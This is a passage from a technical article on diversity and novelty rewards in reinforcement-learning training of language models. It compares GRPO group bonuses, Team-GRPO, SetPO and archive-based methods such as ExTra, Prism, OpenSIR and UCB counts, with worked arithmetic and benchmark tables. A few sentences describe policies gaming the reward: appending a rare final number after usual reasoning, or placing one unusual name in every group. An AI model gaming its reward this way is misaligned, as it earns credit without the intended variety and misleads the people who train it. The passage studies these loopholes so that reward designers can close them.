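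$$\text{own}(y)-\frac{1}{K-1}\,\text{ext}(y)$$

is high. The externality should have a weight of +1, and GRPO gives it −1/(K − 1). A response gains when it lowers its groupmates' rewards, which is why Gao and colleagues compare GRPO to a tournament. With no baseline at all, the externality has a weight of 0.

We can now see what happens to a diversity bonus. Suppose each response earns its quality plus λ times its average distance from its groupmates, and write Φ(y) for the expected distance between y and a fresh sample from the policy. Response y expects a bonus of λΦ(y) for itself. Each of its K − 1 groupmates averages over K − 1 distances, one of which is the distance to y, so between them they gain another λΦ(y) from its presence. The correct weight on λΦ(y) is therefore 2. GRPO's is 1 − 1/(K − 1), so the share of the bonus that survives is

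$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

This is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight. It rises to 49% for groups of 64 but never reaches one half. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* includes a method that penalises repeated final answers within groups of 8 or 16, so by this reckoning it keeps 3/7 of its penalty with groups of 8 and 7/15 with groups of 16.

A weaker bonus matters only when it has to outweigh differences in quality. If all responses are equally good, it makes the update smaller but doesn't change its direction, provided that K is more than two. Diversified GRPO's quality term is probably close to 1 for most responses, which may be why it doubled the average distance between answers despite the distortion.

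The problem is clearest in groups of two. Suppose both responses have quality 0.8 and the reward is q(1 + λD) with λ = 2. If they differ completely (D = 1), each earns 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If they are identical (D = 0), each earns 0.8. In both cases the two rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero after GRPO subtracts the mean. Training therefore doesn't reinforce two different good answers any more than two identical ones.

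The bonus does harm when the two responses differ in quality. Suppose their qualities are 0.8 and 0.6. If the responses are identical in meaning, the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. If they differ completely, the rewards are 2.4 and 1.8, and the advantages grow to +0.3 and −0.3. The bonus therefore triples the push towards the better answer when the pair is diverse, and a larger λ would make that push stronger.

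### Where training settles

Gao and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen3.5-9B with prompts that listed four options and required a single-letter answer, so they could read the policy's probabilities directly from the model. The options had qualities 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the bonus was the share of the other samples in the group that chose a different option, with λ = 1. The table gives the policies the theory predicts and the average reward each would earn.

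| Training method | Best option | Second | Third | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 53.7% | 28.7% | 13.8% | 3.7% | 1.32 |
| No baseline | 75% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 79.2% | 20.8% | 0 | 0 | 1.23 |
| GRPO, K = 4 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0 | 0 | 1.16 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

After 500 training steps the real model came very close to these figures. With GRPO and groups of four, for example, it chose the best option 87.8% of the time and the second 12.2%. With groups of two it always chose the best option, even when λ was 5.

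These runs did not divide by the standard deviation. When Gao and colleagues restored the division, the best option got about 70% at K = 4 and 72% at K = 8. Standard GRPO therefore lost less variety here, though it still dropped the two weakest options. At K = 2 the division cannot help, because it keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

The true optimum is optimal only for this particular reward. It gives the worthless option almost 4% of the probability, so a designer might well prefer the policy that GRPO reaches with groups of eight. But that policy results from a smaller bonus than the designer set, and it changes with the group size.

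### Crediting a response for its effect on the group

Team-GRPO, the correction that Gao and colleagues propose, compares the group's total reward with what the total would have been without the response:

$$A_k = R(\mathcal{G}) - \frac{K}{K-1}\,R(\mathcal{G}\setminus\{y_k\})$$

Here R(𝒢) is the sum of the rewards in the group. The second term recomputes that sum without response k and multiplies it by K/(K − 1) to make up for the smaller group. The result is K times the change that the response makes to the group's average reward.

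Suppose a group of three samples contains answer A twice and answer B once. A has quality 1, B has quality 0.5, and the bonus is again the share of the other samples with a different answer. Each A gets a reward of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and B gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. The group's total reward is 4.5. Without B, the two A samples would get 1 each, so B's advantage under Team-GRPO is 4.5 − 1.5 × 2 = 1.5. Without one A, the remaining pair would get 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, so each A's advantage is 4.5 − 1.5 × 3.5 = −0.75. Team-GRPO makes B more likely because B adds more to the group's total than a second A does.

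For rewards built from pairwise distances, the correction needs no further model calls, because the trainer only has to delete a response's row and column from the distance table and add up the rewards again. A judge that scores the whole group at once would have to run K more times. In groups of two, removing one response leaves no distances, so Team-GRPO estimates the missing term from the remaining response and the rest of the batch.

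The corrected updates are noisier. In one exact calculation, for groups of four or more, their variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times that of updates using the usual kind of baseline. For groups of three, it was over five times as high. Using more prompts per step averages out this noise but doesn't remove GRPO's bias.

### When a larger bonus is enough

If the bonus is added to quality and is the same for both members of a pair, the designer can keep GRPO and multiply λ by 2(K − 1)/(K − 2). The multiplier is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. No multiplier works for groups of two, because both samples get the same bonus and it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. In the four-option test, GRPO with K = 4 and λ = 3 gave 53.8%, 28.6%, 13.0% and 4.6%, almost exactly the optimum for λ = 1.

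When a good response and a poor one are far apart, multiplying quality by distance gives the good one a larger bonus. GRPO shrinks the part of the bonus that the two share and enlarges the part that favours one over the other, so in general no single coefficient can correct both errors.

How much this matters depends on the distance measure. Gao and colleagues calculated how much of Team-GRPO's objective GRPO could reach with its best coefficient. With graded quality and continuous embedding distances, GRPO reached 11% for groups of two, 89% for four and 96% for eight. With distances of 0 or 1, as in DARLING's clusters, it reached 0%, 100% and 99.8% for the same group sizes. Tuning λ should therefore be nearly as good as changing the algorithm for groups of eight with a cluster-based reward. As published, DARLING and Diversified GRPO have no such coefficient, so the designer would first have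 to rewrite the reward as Q(1 + λD).

### Tests on survey answers and open-ended prompts

A diversity term can also train the policy toward a particular mixture of answers. GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions and the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer. Gao and colleagues told Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. Each response's reward was twice the share of respondents who chose its answer, minus the share of the other responses to the same prompt that gave that answer. The average reward is highest when the policy gives each answer as often as the respondents did.

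GRPO weakens the penalty for matching other samples in the group, which leaves too much reward on popular answers. If the survey's shares are 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, GRPO with groups of eight should converge to 67.5%, 32.5%, 0% and 0%. With groups of two, the penalty disappears and only the most common answer should remain.

Training confirmed this on 510 unseen questions. The error, the sum of squared differences between the policy's shares and the survey's, was 0.20 before training. GRPO with two samples per question raised it to 0.49, and the resulting policy gave the same answer at least 90% of the time on 97% of the test questions. Team-GRPO, also with two samples per question, lowered the error to 0.08. GRPO with larger groups lowered it only to 0.18, and training without a baseline lowered it to 0.13.

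For open-ended writing, Gao and colleagues trained the same model on 4,000 user prompts with the reward q(1 + 2D), where D is mean embedding distance. They then sampled ten answers to each of 400 NoveltyBench prompts. Utility in the table sums the quality of the answers that add something new, giving later answers less weight.

| Training | Distinct answers | Utility | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
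| None | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

GRPO reduced variety even though the reward included a sizeable diversity bonus. With groups of two, raising the bonus weight λ from 0.25 to 2 lowered the average distance between groupmates late in training from 0.193 to 0.147. Under Team-GRPO, distance rose with λ. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also found more distinct answers after Team-GRPO than after GRPO at both group sizes.

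The gain over the untrained model is much smaller, about a quarter of an answer in ten. Team-GRPO mostly preserved existing variety while quality improved, much as DARLING did on the 8B Llama model. DARLING did this with ordinary mean subtraction in groups of eight, whereas GRPO lost variety in the test by Gao and colleagues. One likely reason is that DARLING gives no reward to a response repeated by its whole group, while q(1 + 2D) still gives it its full quality score.

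### Leave-one-out credit in SetPO

Earlier in 2026 a different team had already credited responses for what they add to the group. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, give each group an overall diversity score, based on how crowded the neighbourhood of each response is. The credit for a response is

$$s_i = \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{G})-\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{G}\setminus\{y_i\})$$

the group's diversity score minus its score without that response. For this diversity measure, Team-GRPO's advantage is the same credit multiplied by K. SetPO computes ordinary GRPO advantages from correctness alone and adds the credit afterwards, so subtracting the mean never cancels any of it. The method needs at least three responses, because the remaining ones must still form a pair.

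One test used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With seven samples per problem in training, SetPO raised the number of problems with at least two different correct solutions from 351 to 415. With three samples, where GRPO would keep only a quarter of a pairwise bonus, the number rose from 321 to 403. But *SetPO* compares the method with GRPO without any diversity bonus, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of leave-one-out credit from the benefit of rewarding diversity in any form.

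### Larger groups

More samples per prompt make rare answers more likely to appear in the group and let a pairwise bonus keep slightly more of its weight, but neither effect guarantees a more varied policy. Gao and colleagues calculated the outcome for a reward that multiplies correctness by the number of solution strategies in the group. GRPO reached 67% of Team-GRPO's objective with groups of two but 44% with groups of eight, because it converged on a single correct strategy.

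When Albalak and colleagues increased the group size of Diversified GRPO from 8 to 64, the number of distinct answers in 64 samples fell from 33.4 to 24.5, and quality fell from 77.3 to 69.1. The reward in these runs also included distance from the model's early outputs, which may have caused part of the decline. Still, there is little reason to expect that larger groups alone will increase variety. Correcting the credit assignment with Team-GRPO helped even in groups of two.

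### Repetition that group rewards leave alone

Group rewards don't discourage repetition across prompts. For example, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos use a bonus for unusual names. A story gets the full bonus for a heroine called Maya if no other story in its group has a Maya, so the policy can get that bonus every time by putting one Maya in each group, whatever the prompt. Team-GRPO would not change this, because it corrects how responses share credit within a group and does not compare groups.

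Group rewards also don't depend on where the group lies. If all eight stories were set at a lighthouse instead of in the woods, with the same distances between them, their diversity scores would stay the same. The policy can therefore earn the bonus by spreading out around the answers it already favoured. Albalak and colleagues found signs of this in Diversified GRPO. It produced 37.1 distinct answers per prompt, but only 6.0 remained after they removed responses that were poor or too close to the original model's.

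The dappled-grey filly prompt from NoveltyBench shows the same thing on a small scale. After GRPO training with groups of two, Qwen3.5-9B answered with lists of names, and six of the ten lists began with Mist. After Team-GRPO training, it began each answer by recommending a single name, and the judge counted nine distinct answers out of ten. These included Cloudstrider, Ashen Peak and Hemlock Storm, but also Mistweave, Mistynose and Mistborn.

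## Measuring against an archive of past outputs

With a group reward, the policy can stop writing kitchen-scale stories, return to them 200 steps later and get the full novelty reward again. An archive of outputs from earlier steps prevents this. The idea comes from novelty search, an evolutionary method that Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008. It selects candidates that behave differently from their contemporaries and from an archive of earlier candidates.

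An archive also avoids the distortion that GRPO causes in group rewards. The archive usually stays fixed while the trainer scores a group, so an unusual response raises its own reward without raising its groupmates'. Subtracting the group's mean then reduces noise without causing that distortion. But comparing responses only with a fixed archive misses repetition within the current step. If all eight stories in a group are copies of one new story, each gets the same high reward, so training does nothing to make them more varied. Some systems therefore compare each response with the archive and its groupmates together.

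### What the archive stores

The most direct archive keeps past texts or their embeddings. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) stores embeddings of solutions to mathematics problems. Embedding the responses and computing the distances added about 200 seconds to each training step, while comparing four-word sequences instead added about 37. Pass@16 was higher with embeddings (73.2%) than with word sequences (68.2%).

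Comparing outputs by their wording can miss repetition altogether. The clearest evidence comes from self-play, in which one copy of a model writes mathematics problems and another learns by answering them. R-Zero, a self-play system from 2025, penalises a problem for sharing word sequences with others in its batch. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, sorted 200 of its fifth-round problems by what they asked for. Three kinds made up 59.5% of the sample, yet R-Zero's clustering had split the largest kind into 22 clusters. Because the penalty depends on cluster size, this split removed most of the penalty for repeating that kind of problem. R-Zero has no archive, but comparing wording against an archive would miss the same kind of repetition.

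An archive can also store how often each kind of output has appeared, instead of the outputs themselves. In mathematics, *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* counts final answers. Free text has to be sorted another way, and *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no hand-made categories. The trainer summarises the model's internal activations for a prompt and response as one vector, projects it onto k random directions, and keeps only the signs. Those k signs pick one of 2ᵏ buckets, and the response receives a bonus of β/√n, where n is the number of responses in its bucket so far. The trainer updates the count as it works through a batch, so a second copy of a response in the same batch receives a smaller bonus than the first.

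A network can replace the table of counts, as in *Count Counts* (2025). The method labels each visit +1 or −1 by a coin flip and trains the network to predict the label. For an input seen n times, the best prediction is the average of its n labels, and the expected square of that average is 1/n. A prediction closer to zero therefore suggests a more familiar input, and the network can generalise to similar inputs that it hasn't seen.

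### Counting kinds of mathematics problems

Prism, which Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, built on R-Zero, keeps one count for each of 128 clusters of problems. Before training, Mishra embedded about 12,500 problems from a standard mathematics dataset, grouped them into the clusters, and fixed the cluster centres. During training, each new problem belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre. After a batch with mₖ problems in cluster k, the trainer updates that cluster's count:

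$$n_k \leftarrow 0.99\,n_k + 0.01\,m_k$$

The reward for a problem in cluster c is

$$r = g(p)\,\Big(1 + 5\,e^{-n_c/\bar n}\Big)$$

where n̄ is the average count over all clusters. The factor g(p) measures difficulty through p, the share of the solver's attempts that agree with its most common answer. It peaks at 75% and is zero below 50% or above 90%, so a problem of the wrong difficulty earns nothing however rare its cluster.

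The bracket equals 6 for a problem in an empty cluster, about 2.8 in a cluster with an average count, and 1.25 in one with three times the average. The formula uses the ratio of a count to the average, so doubling every count doesn't change the bracket, and the incentive doesn't fade just because training has gone on for a long time.

Mishra trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with R-Zero and with Prism for four rounds each. The last column gives the solver's accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems.

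| Questioner | Clusters in use | Share of problems in ten largest clusters | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| Prism | 107 | 42.4% | 81.0% |

R-Zero narrowed the range of problems, while Prism widened it. One R-Zero cluster held 951 problems, almost all about finding the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another. Prism's solver also scored highest on six of seven mathematics benchmarks and beat R-Zero by about four points on AMC, a set of American high-school competition problems.

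The evidence that the archive caused the better scores is weaker, because Prism also restarts the questioner from the latest solver in every round. With the cluster reward alone, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 0.86 points, or about four problems in 500. The coverage figures favour Prism because they use the same clusters as the reward. The clusters also never change, so an entirely new kind of problem gets the count of the nearest existing cluster.

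*OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) replaces the counts with a detector trained on a buffer of problems that the solver has already practised. The questioner is penalised for problems that lie too close to these in the solver's internal representation. Measuring familiarity to the solver is sensible because the solver is the model that has to learn from the problems. Lee, Nam and colleagues found that self-play without the detector improved at first and then got worse, while adding the detector kept performance rising over many more rounds.

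Li, Huang and colleagues rebuilt OCNR from its published description and saw little benefit. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, it scored 49.6 against R-Zero's 49.1 on a Qwen model, and 28.1 against 28.3 on a Llama-based one. But they compared each method's best round out of five, so their results are weak evidence about whether OCNR prevents a decline in later rounds. Their version also represents everything the solver has practised by a single central point, which is a crude summary of many different kinds of problems.

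### What the archive admits

ExTra admits only correct solutions, and only correct solutions can earn its novelty bonus. The bonus is

$$b_i = 1-\max_{z\in M}\cos(z_i,z)$$

where zᵢ is the embedding of solution i, and M holds the six most recent correct solutions to the same problem plus the other correct ones in the current group. As in SetPO, the trainer computes ordinary GRPO advantages from correctness and adds the bonus afterwards. When every solution in a group is correct, the GRPO advantages are all zero and the bonus is the only thing that distinguishes them.

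Hu, Jia and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 250 steps. Adding only the novelty bonus raised average pass@1 across six benchmarks from 47.1% to 51.1% and average pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. The full method, which also restarts failed attempts from promising partial solutions, reached 52.0% and 73.2%. With the bonus five times as strong, the full method fell to 41.6% and 60.9%, worse than with no bonus, even though the bonus required correctness.

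Stories have no answer key, but a quality threshold can take its place. The threshold has to apply both to entering the archive and to earning the novelty bonus. If the archive admits every story, a garbled story about a kitchen scale makes a later good one score as less novel. If the archive admits only good stories but any story can earn the bonus, the policy can write the same garbled story at every step and earn the bonus each time, because it never enters the archive.

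*OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025) uses self-play, training a single model to write problems and solve them. Its archive starts with "What is 1+1?" and has a weak quality check, accepting every new problem with a valid format. Without the novelty term, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model covered 3,328 mathematical concepts instead of 5,914, and its average score on mathematics fell from 29.6 to 26.8. OpenSIR also rewards problems on which the solver's answers mostly agree, and human checkers found that the share of sound problems rose from under half to 94% during training.

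R-Zero has a similar check on agreement, but its share of sound problems fell from 76.5% to 39.5% in five rounds. Li, Huang and colleagues added a novelty check that compared each problem with eight others from the same batch. This improved R-Zero's best score. But contradictory problems can also be novel, and without a separate check for flawed problems, performance still collapsed within ten rounds.

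### One archive per prompt or one for all

ExTra keeps a separate archive for each problem, and these archives fill slowly. ExTra's training used 136,000 prompts, counting repeats. With 17,000 different problems, for example, each would come up only eight times. If training goes through its prompts only once, as it may with a large collection of user requests, each prompt's archive is still empty when the prompt comes up.

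ExTra's archive is also short. Its memory holds six solutions, the same number as a group, so a group in which every solution is correct replaces the whole memory. The archive then covers only the most recent visit to the problem. Hu, Jia and colleagues did not test the bonus without the memory, so some or all of the gain may come from comparing solutions within the same group.

Prism and OpenSIR use a shared archive, which suits them because the questioner always has the same task. R-Zero's questioner always receives the same instruction, so a shared archive of its problems is equivalent to a per-prompt archive. The success of Prism and OpenSIR doesn't show that a shared archive would work for an assistant that answers many different requests. Answers to one prompt could make answers to another count as less novel, just as visits to earlier maps made later maps count as less novel for Henaff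 and colleagues' agents.

*CDE* compromises between the two by hashing the prompt together with the response, so answers to unrelated prompts should mostly fall into different buckets even though all prompts share one table. A designer could also group similar prompts and keep one archive for each group, so that all requests for stories about a girl and her dog share an archive.

### How quickly old entries should fade

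A count that only grows eventually makes the bonus irrelevant. In the earlier example, answer A has quality 1.0 and answer B has quality 0.9. Suppose the nth copy of an answer earns its quality plus 1/√n, and the policy gives one answer per step, always the one with the higher reward. The policy picks B only when B's bonus exceeds A's by more than 0.1. Since A's bonus is always positive, B's must be above 0.1, which is true only for its first 99 copies. The policy therefore writes B at most 99 times, however long training lasts.

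Most of those copies come early. The 50th B appears after about 580 As, and the 90th only after about 34,000. In general, with a bonus of β/√n and a quality gap of Δ, the weaker answer appears fewer than (β/Δ)² times. A count bonus that never fades is therefore useful for trying every answer often enough to find the best one, but unsuitable for training a policy that still writes both answers at the end.

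The outcome changes if the counts decay, meaning that the trainer multiplies both counts by a number slightly below 1 before adding each new answer. Old answers then count for less and less, the total stays bounded, and B's bonus recovers whenever the policy rarely produces B. The table gives B's long-run share of the answers.

| Decay per step | Steps until an entry loses half its weight | Long-run share of B |
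|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | about 40% |
| 0.99 | 69 | about 22% |
| 0.999 | 693 | about 6% |
| no decay | never | falls to 0 |

The decay rate sets both how far back the archive reaches and how much quality the policy will give up for variety. A designer who slows the decay to catch older repetition also weakens the bonus, and has to raise β to compensate.

Prism avoids this coupling by dividing each count by the average count. Its decay of 0.99 per batch gives the same half-life of about 69 batches, but the questioner trains for only six steps in each of four rounds, or 24 batches in total. Problems from the first batch still have about 79% of their original weight at the end, so Prism's results provide almost no evidence about the effect of forgetting. Testing the decay setting properly would require a much longer run.

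The other common method is to keep a fixed number of recent entries, as ExTra does. The policy can then return to old answers as soon as they drop out of the archive. If the archive holds the last six answers, a policy that writes one answer per step can cycle through seven answers forever without repeating any it contains. Without an archive, the cycle can be even shorter. For example, *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play systems that vary their problems within each batch but repeat the same kinds from round to round.

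### Nearest entry or mean distance

With an archive that keeps growing, distance to the nearest entry shrinks even if the policy never changes. Imagine that every possible answer is a point on a circle of length 1, and that the policy picks points at random. The expected distance from a new point to the nearest of n earlier ones is

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)}$$

The policy's average novelty score is 0.25 with one entry in the archive, 0.05 with nine, and 0.005 with 99. The score falls by 98% even though the policy is exactly as varied as it was at the start.

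The circle exaggerates how fast the distance shrinks, because it has only one dimension. In d dimensions, the distance is roughly proportional to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of outputs in the archive. Doubling the archive halves the distance on the circle but lowers it by only about 7% in ten dimensions. Text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, though the answers to a single prompt probably vary along far fewer.

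How shrinking distances affect training depends on how the reward combines novelty with quality. If the reward is quality times distance and the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation, halving every distance leaves the advantages unchanged. If the trainer adds distance to the quality score, halving every distance halves the weight of novelty relative to quality. OpenSIR adds the two, measuring distance to the nearest entry in an archive that never removes anything. Kwan and colleagues report that its performance eventually levels off, and shrinking distances may be part of the reason.

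Mean distance doesn't shrink as the archive grows. On the circle, its expected value is 0.25 for any number of entries. It also takes little memory to compute. For embeddings of length one, the mean distance from y to the archive is 1 − y·m, where m is the average of all the stored vectors, so the trainer needs to keep only m. But mean distance can fail to detect copies when the archive is varied. If two entries are on opposite sides of the circle, every point has a mean distance of 0.25 from them, including the entries themselves, so an exact copy of either one gets the same score as a point midway between them.

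Distance to the nearest entry identifies gaps in the archive, but it ignores frequency. An answer that the policy has written once counts as much as one it has written a thousand times, and if the archive never drops entries, a good answer can earn the novelty reward only once. Counts per cluster fall between nearest-entry distance and average similarity. They distinguish rare kinds of answers from common ones and still allow an occasional repeat. Li, Huang and colleagues describe R-Diverse as giving equal weight to the closest match and the average similarity.

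A designer who wants to use nearest-entry distance can keep the scores from shrinking by capping the archive's size, as ExTra does, or by rescaling the scores. *Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) rescales a robot's novelty reward by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, so only situations more novel than the recent average are rewarded. Yardımcı set the weight so that novelty would bring 10% as much reward as one successful task. In a replay of stored episodes, this fell to 4–5% and then recovered to 8–9%. When the running averages started from default values instead of real data, novelty brought more reward than two successes. Rescaling also keeps the bonus going after the robot has found everything worth finding. In the first pair of training runs, the novelty reward did not improve performance on tasks the robot could not already do.

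### Showing the policy what the archive contains

A different remedy is to keep the bonus unchanged and give the policy the counts used to compute it. Creus Castanyer and colleagues did this with their agents, in a method they call SOFE (Stationary Objectives for Exploration). In a maze, the agent receives the number of visits to every cell along with its own position.

In one maze, the agent had to carry out 75 coordinated actions before it received any reward. Three of the learning algorithms came close to the best possible result only when the agent could see the counts, even though one of them had a recurrent memory and could in principle have kept count itself. The results were more mixed on DeepSea, a grid task that gets harder with size. There, Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared SOFE with DeRL, an earlier method that trains one policy to explore and another to do the task. With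 the learning algorithm DQN, SOFE scored 0.42 on the largest grid and DeRL scored 0.10. With PPO, SOFE scored 0.07 on the second-largest grid and DeRL scored 0.63.

Like DeRL, Morere and Ramos (2020) separate exploration from the task in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*. They point out that when an agent learns a single estimate of future reward, that estimate still includes old exploration bonuses after they have shrunk, so the agent keeps exploring places where the bonus is now small. They learn separate estimates for the task and for exploration, and can switch exploration off at any time. For language models, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) suggests that separate policies may help, but notes that most current methods use one fixed weight for the bonus.

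SOFE's gains may not carry over fully to language models. The algorithms in its tests all learn estimates of future reward, and those estimates become wrong when the bonus shifts. GRPO doesn't learn such estimates. It compares rewards that the trainer has just computed from the current archive, so it doesn't have this source of error and wouldn't benefit from removing it.

The second reason is that the policy learns to avoid earlier answers listed in the prompt, but has no reason to vary its first answer. With answers A and B from before, A earns more when the list is empty, so the best policy always writes A. When the list contains A, the best policy writes B. Ten users who each ask once, with no list, therefore all get A, while one user who asks ten times gets variety, provided that the earlier answers stay in the conversation.

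SOFE's idea therefore fits best where a record also exists after training. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) works in such a setting, with agents that operate web applications. The agent earns a reward only for behaviour that its own history doesn't cover, so it has to remember what it has tried, and it can use the same memory in a new application. SOFE's idea also suits the questioner in self-play, because users never talk to the questioner. Prism's 128 counts would fit easily into the questioner's instructions. OpenSIR already does part of this by showing the model one archived problem as a starting point for several new ones. However, the model can't learn from a single entry what else the archive contains.

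## What happened when group and archive references were compared

In theory, a group reward produces variety at every checkpoint but lets the policy repeat itself over time. An archive reward discourages that repetition but may leave each checkpoint with a single answer. Yuda Song, Julia Kempe and Remi Munos compared the two rewards in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two sets of mathematics questions, one with 7,500 from the standard MATH dataset and the other with 3,840 harder ones.

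In these experiments, only the final answer determines whether a response is new, and mathematically equivalent answers count as the same. This makes an archive easy to keep, because even with many samples, the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average.

### How lost variety spreads to unsolved questions

Song, Kempe and Munos first compared ordinary GRPO training with drawing the same number of samples from the untrained model. Training solved questions faster at first, but plain sampling eventually solved more of them. The trained policy also gave fewer distinct answers, even on questions it had never solved.

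GRPO gets no signal from unsolved questions because every answer to them earns zero, so the policy must have lost variety on them through updates from other questions. This is a reason to reward novelty among wrong answers too, since nothing else in the reward distinguishes responses to an unsolved question. A bonus that only correct solutions can earn, like the one in ExTra, doesn't help on these questions.

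### Counting past answers or current repeats

The archive method, UCB, gives an answer a bonus of 1/√N, up to a maximum of 1, where N is the number of times the policy has given that answer to the question so far. It is named after the "upper confidence bound", a classic rule for deciding when to try uncertain options. The group method, Batch, subtracts 1/8 for every other response in a group of eight that gives the same answer.

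The trainer multiplies either term by 0.1 or 0.2 and adds it after computing GRPO's advantages. The Batch penalty therefore keeps half its ideal weight. If it were part of the reward, subtracting the group's mean would reduce that to 3/7. The trainer also leaves the final answer's tokens out of the update, because otherwise the policy could learn to get the bonus by writing a rare number after its usual reasoning.

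With plain UCB, the policy solved more questions and tried more answers during training, but its test scores did not reliably improve. Song and colleagues attribute this to a difference between mathematics and the problems UCB was invented for, where rewards are noisy and trying an option again gives more information about it. A wrong answer to a mathematics question is wrong every time, but UCB still gives the policy a bonus for repeating it, though a smaller one each time. They suspect that these repeats hurt performance on new questions.

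The experiments included two corrections that can make the bonus negative. UCB-Mean subtracts the average bonus of the other responses in the group. Suppose the policy has given one answer 100 times, for a bonus of 0.1, and another 400 times, for a bonus of 0.05. If a group contains the first answer once and the second seven times, the first still gets a bonus of 0.05 under UCB-Mean, although it is hardly new. UCB-Con subtracts a constant instead. With a constant of 0.5, both answers get a penalty, and only answers with a count below four get a positive bonus.

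For the MATH questions, the constant was 1, so the bonus could never be positive. An answer with a count of one got zero, and more frequent answers got a penalty. In these experiments, penalising repeated answers worked better than rewarding novel ones. Rewarding unique answers within a group also brought no meaningful improvement.

The constant cancels out of the average update, so it isn't obvious why it should help. The benefit may come from noise in small groups, or from another rule in UCB-Mean and UCB-Con that switches the bonus off when every answer in the group is correct. Without that rule, training would push the policy away from correct answers just because they are common.

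### Accuracy and variety at the end of training

The table gives pass@1 and pass@32 for the last checkpoint, in percent. The scores are averages over several mathematics tests and three training runs.

| Training | Llama, MATH | Llama, harder set | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
| UCB | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
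| UCB-Mean | 23.3 / 41.4 | 22.1 / 37.2 | 38.7 / 58.6 | 40.7 / 60.3 |
| UCB-Con | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Batch | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

UCB-Con had the best pass@1 in three of the four settings, and Batch had the best pass@32 in three. Batch beat UCB-Con on pass@32 in all four, but in two of them the gap was less than a point, which is within the variation between runs.

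The difference is clearer over the course of training. From the best checkpoint to the last, pass@32 fell by an average of about 7 points with GRPO, 5.5 with UCB-Con and 4 with Batch across the four settings. At the best checkpoints, UCB-Con had the highest pass@1 in all four settings. These results favour the archive for a developer who will select the best checkpoint and sample one answer per question, and the group penalty for one who will train for a long time and sample many answers.

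Song and colleagues also measured variety within single checkpoints. The next table shows the number of distinct answers in a group of eight and the entropy of the policy's next-token choices. The entropy figures are for Qwen after 400 steps on the harder set.

| Training | Distinct answers, solved questions | Distinct answers, unsolved questions | Entropy, correct responses | Entropy, wrong responses |
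|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.28 | 4.81 | 0.080 | 0.096 |
| UCB-Con | 2.27 | 4.86 | 0.084 | 0.103 |
| Batch | 2.28 | 5.39 | 0.086 | 0.153 |

UCB-Con accumulated more distinct answers than Batch over training and solved more training questions, but a single group from UCB-Con was hardly more varied than one from GRPO. On unsolved questions, Batch groups averaged over half a distinct answer more than GRPO groups, but they had no more on solved questions. The entropy figures show the same pattern but are weak evidence, because they come from two runs and Batch's entropy on wrong responses had a standard deviation of 0.07.

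Two extreme cases explain the pattern. On a question that the policy can't solve, a policy with an archive bonus can answer 7 eight times in one step, 12 eight times in the next and 15 eight times in the one after. It always picks the answer with the lowest count in the archive, so the archive fills evenly while every group consists of eight identical answers.

With a group penalty, the policy can give the same eight different answers at every step. No group contains a repeat, so there is no penalty. But the policy never tries a ninth answer, which may be the right one. A real policy samples its answers independently, so it can't avoid repeats completely. With eight equally likely answers, the expected penalty is 7/64, or about 0.11, for each response and zero for a ninth answer. This leaves some incentive to try new answers, but training can reinforce a ninth answer only if the policy samples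 it.

### An archive of mistakes

An archive can also record only the policy's errors. In *The Past Is Not Past*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cluster a policy's past wrong responses to each question, using the model's internal signals at the start of its final answer. A new wrong response loses more reward if it belongs to a larger cluster. They tested this method on three models against DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 was about 1 to 6 points higher than with DAPO, and pass@128 was about 1 to 4 points higher.

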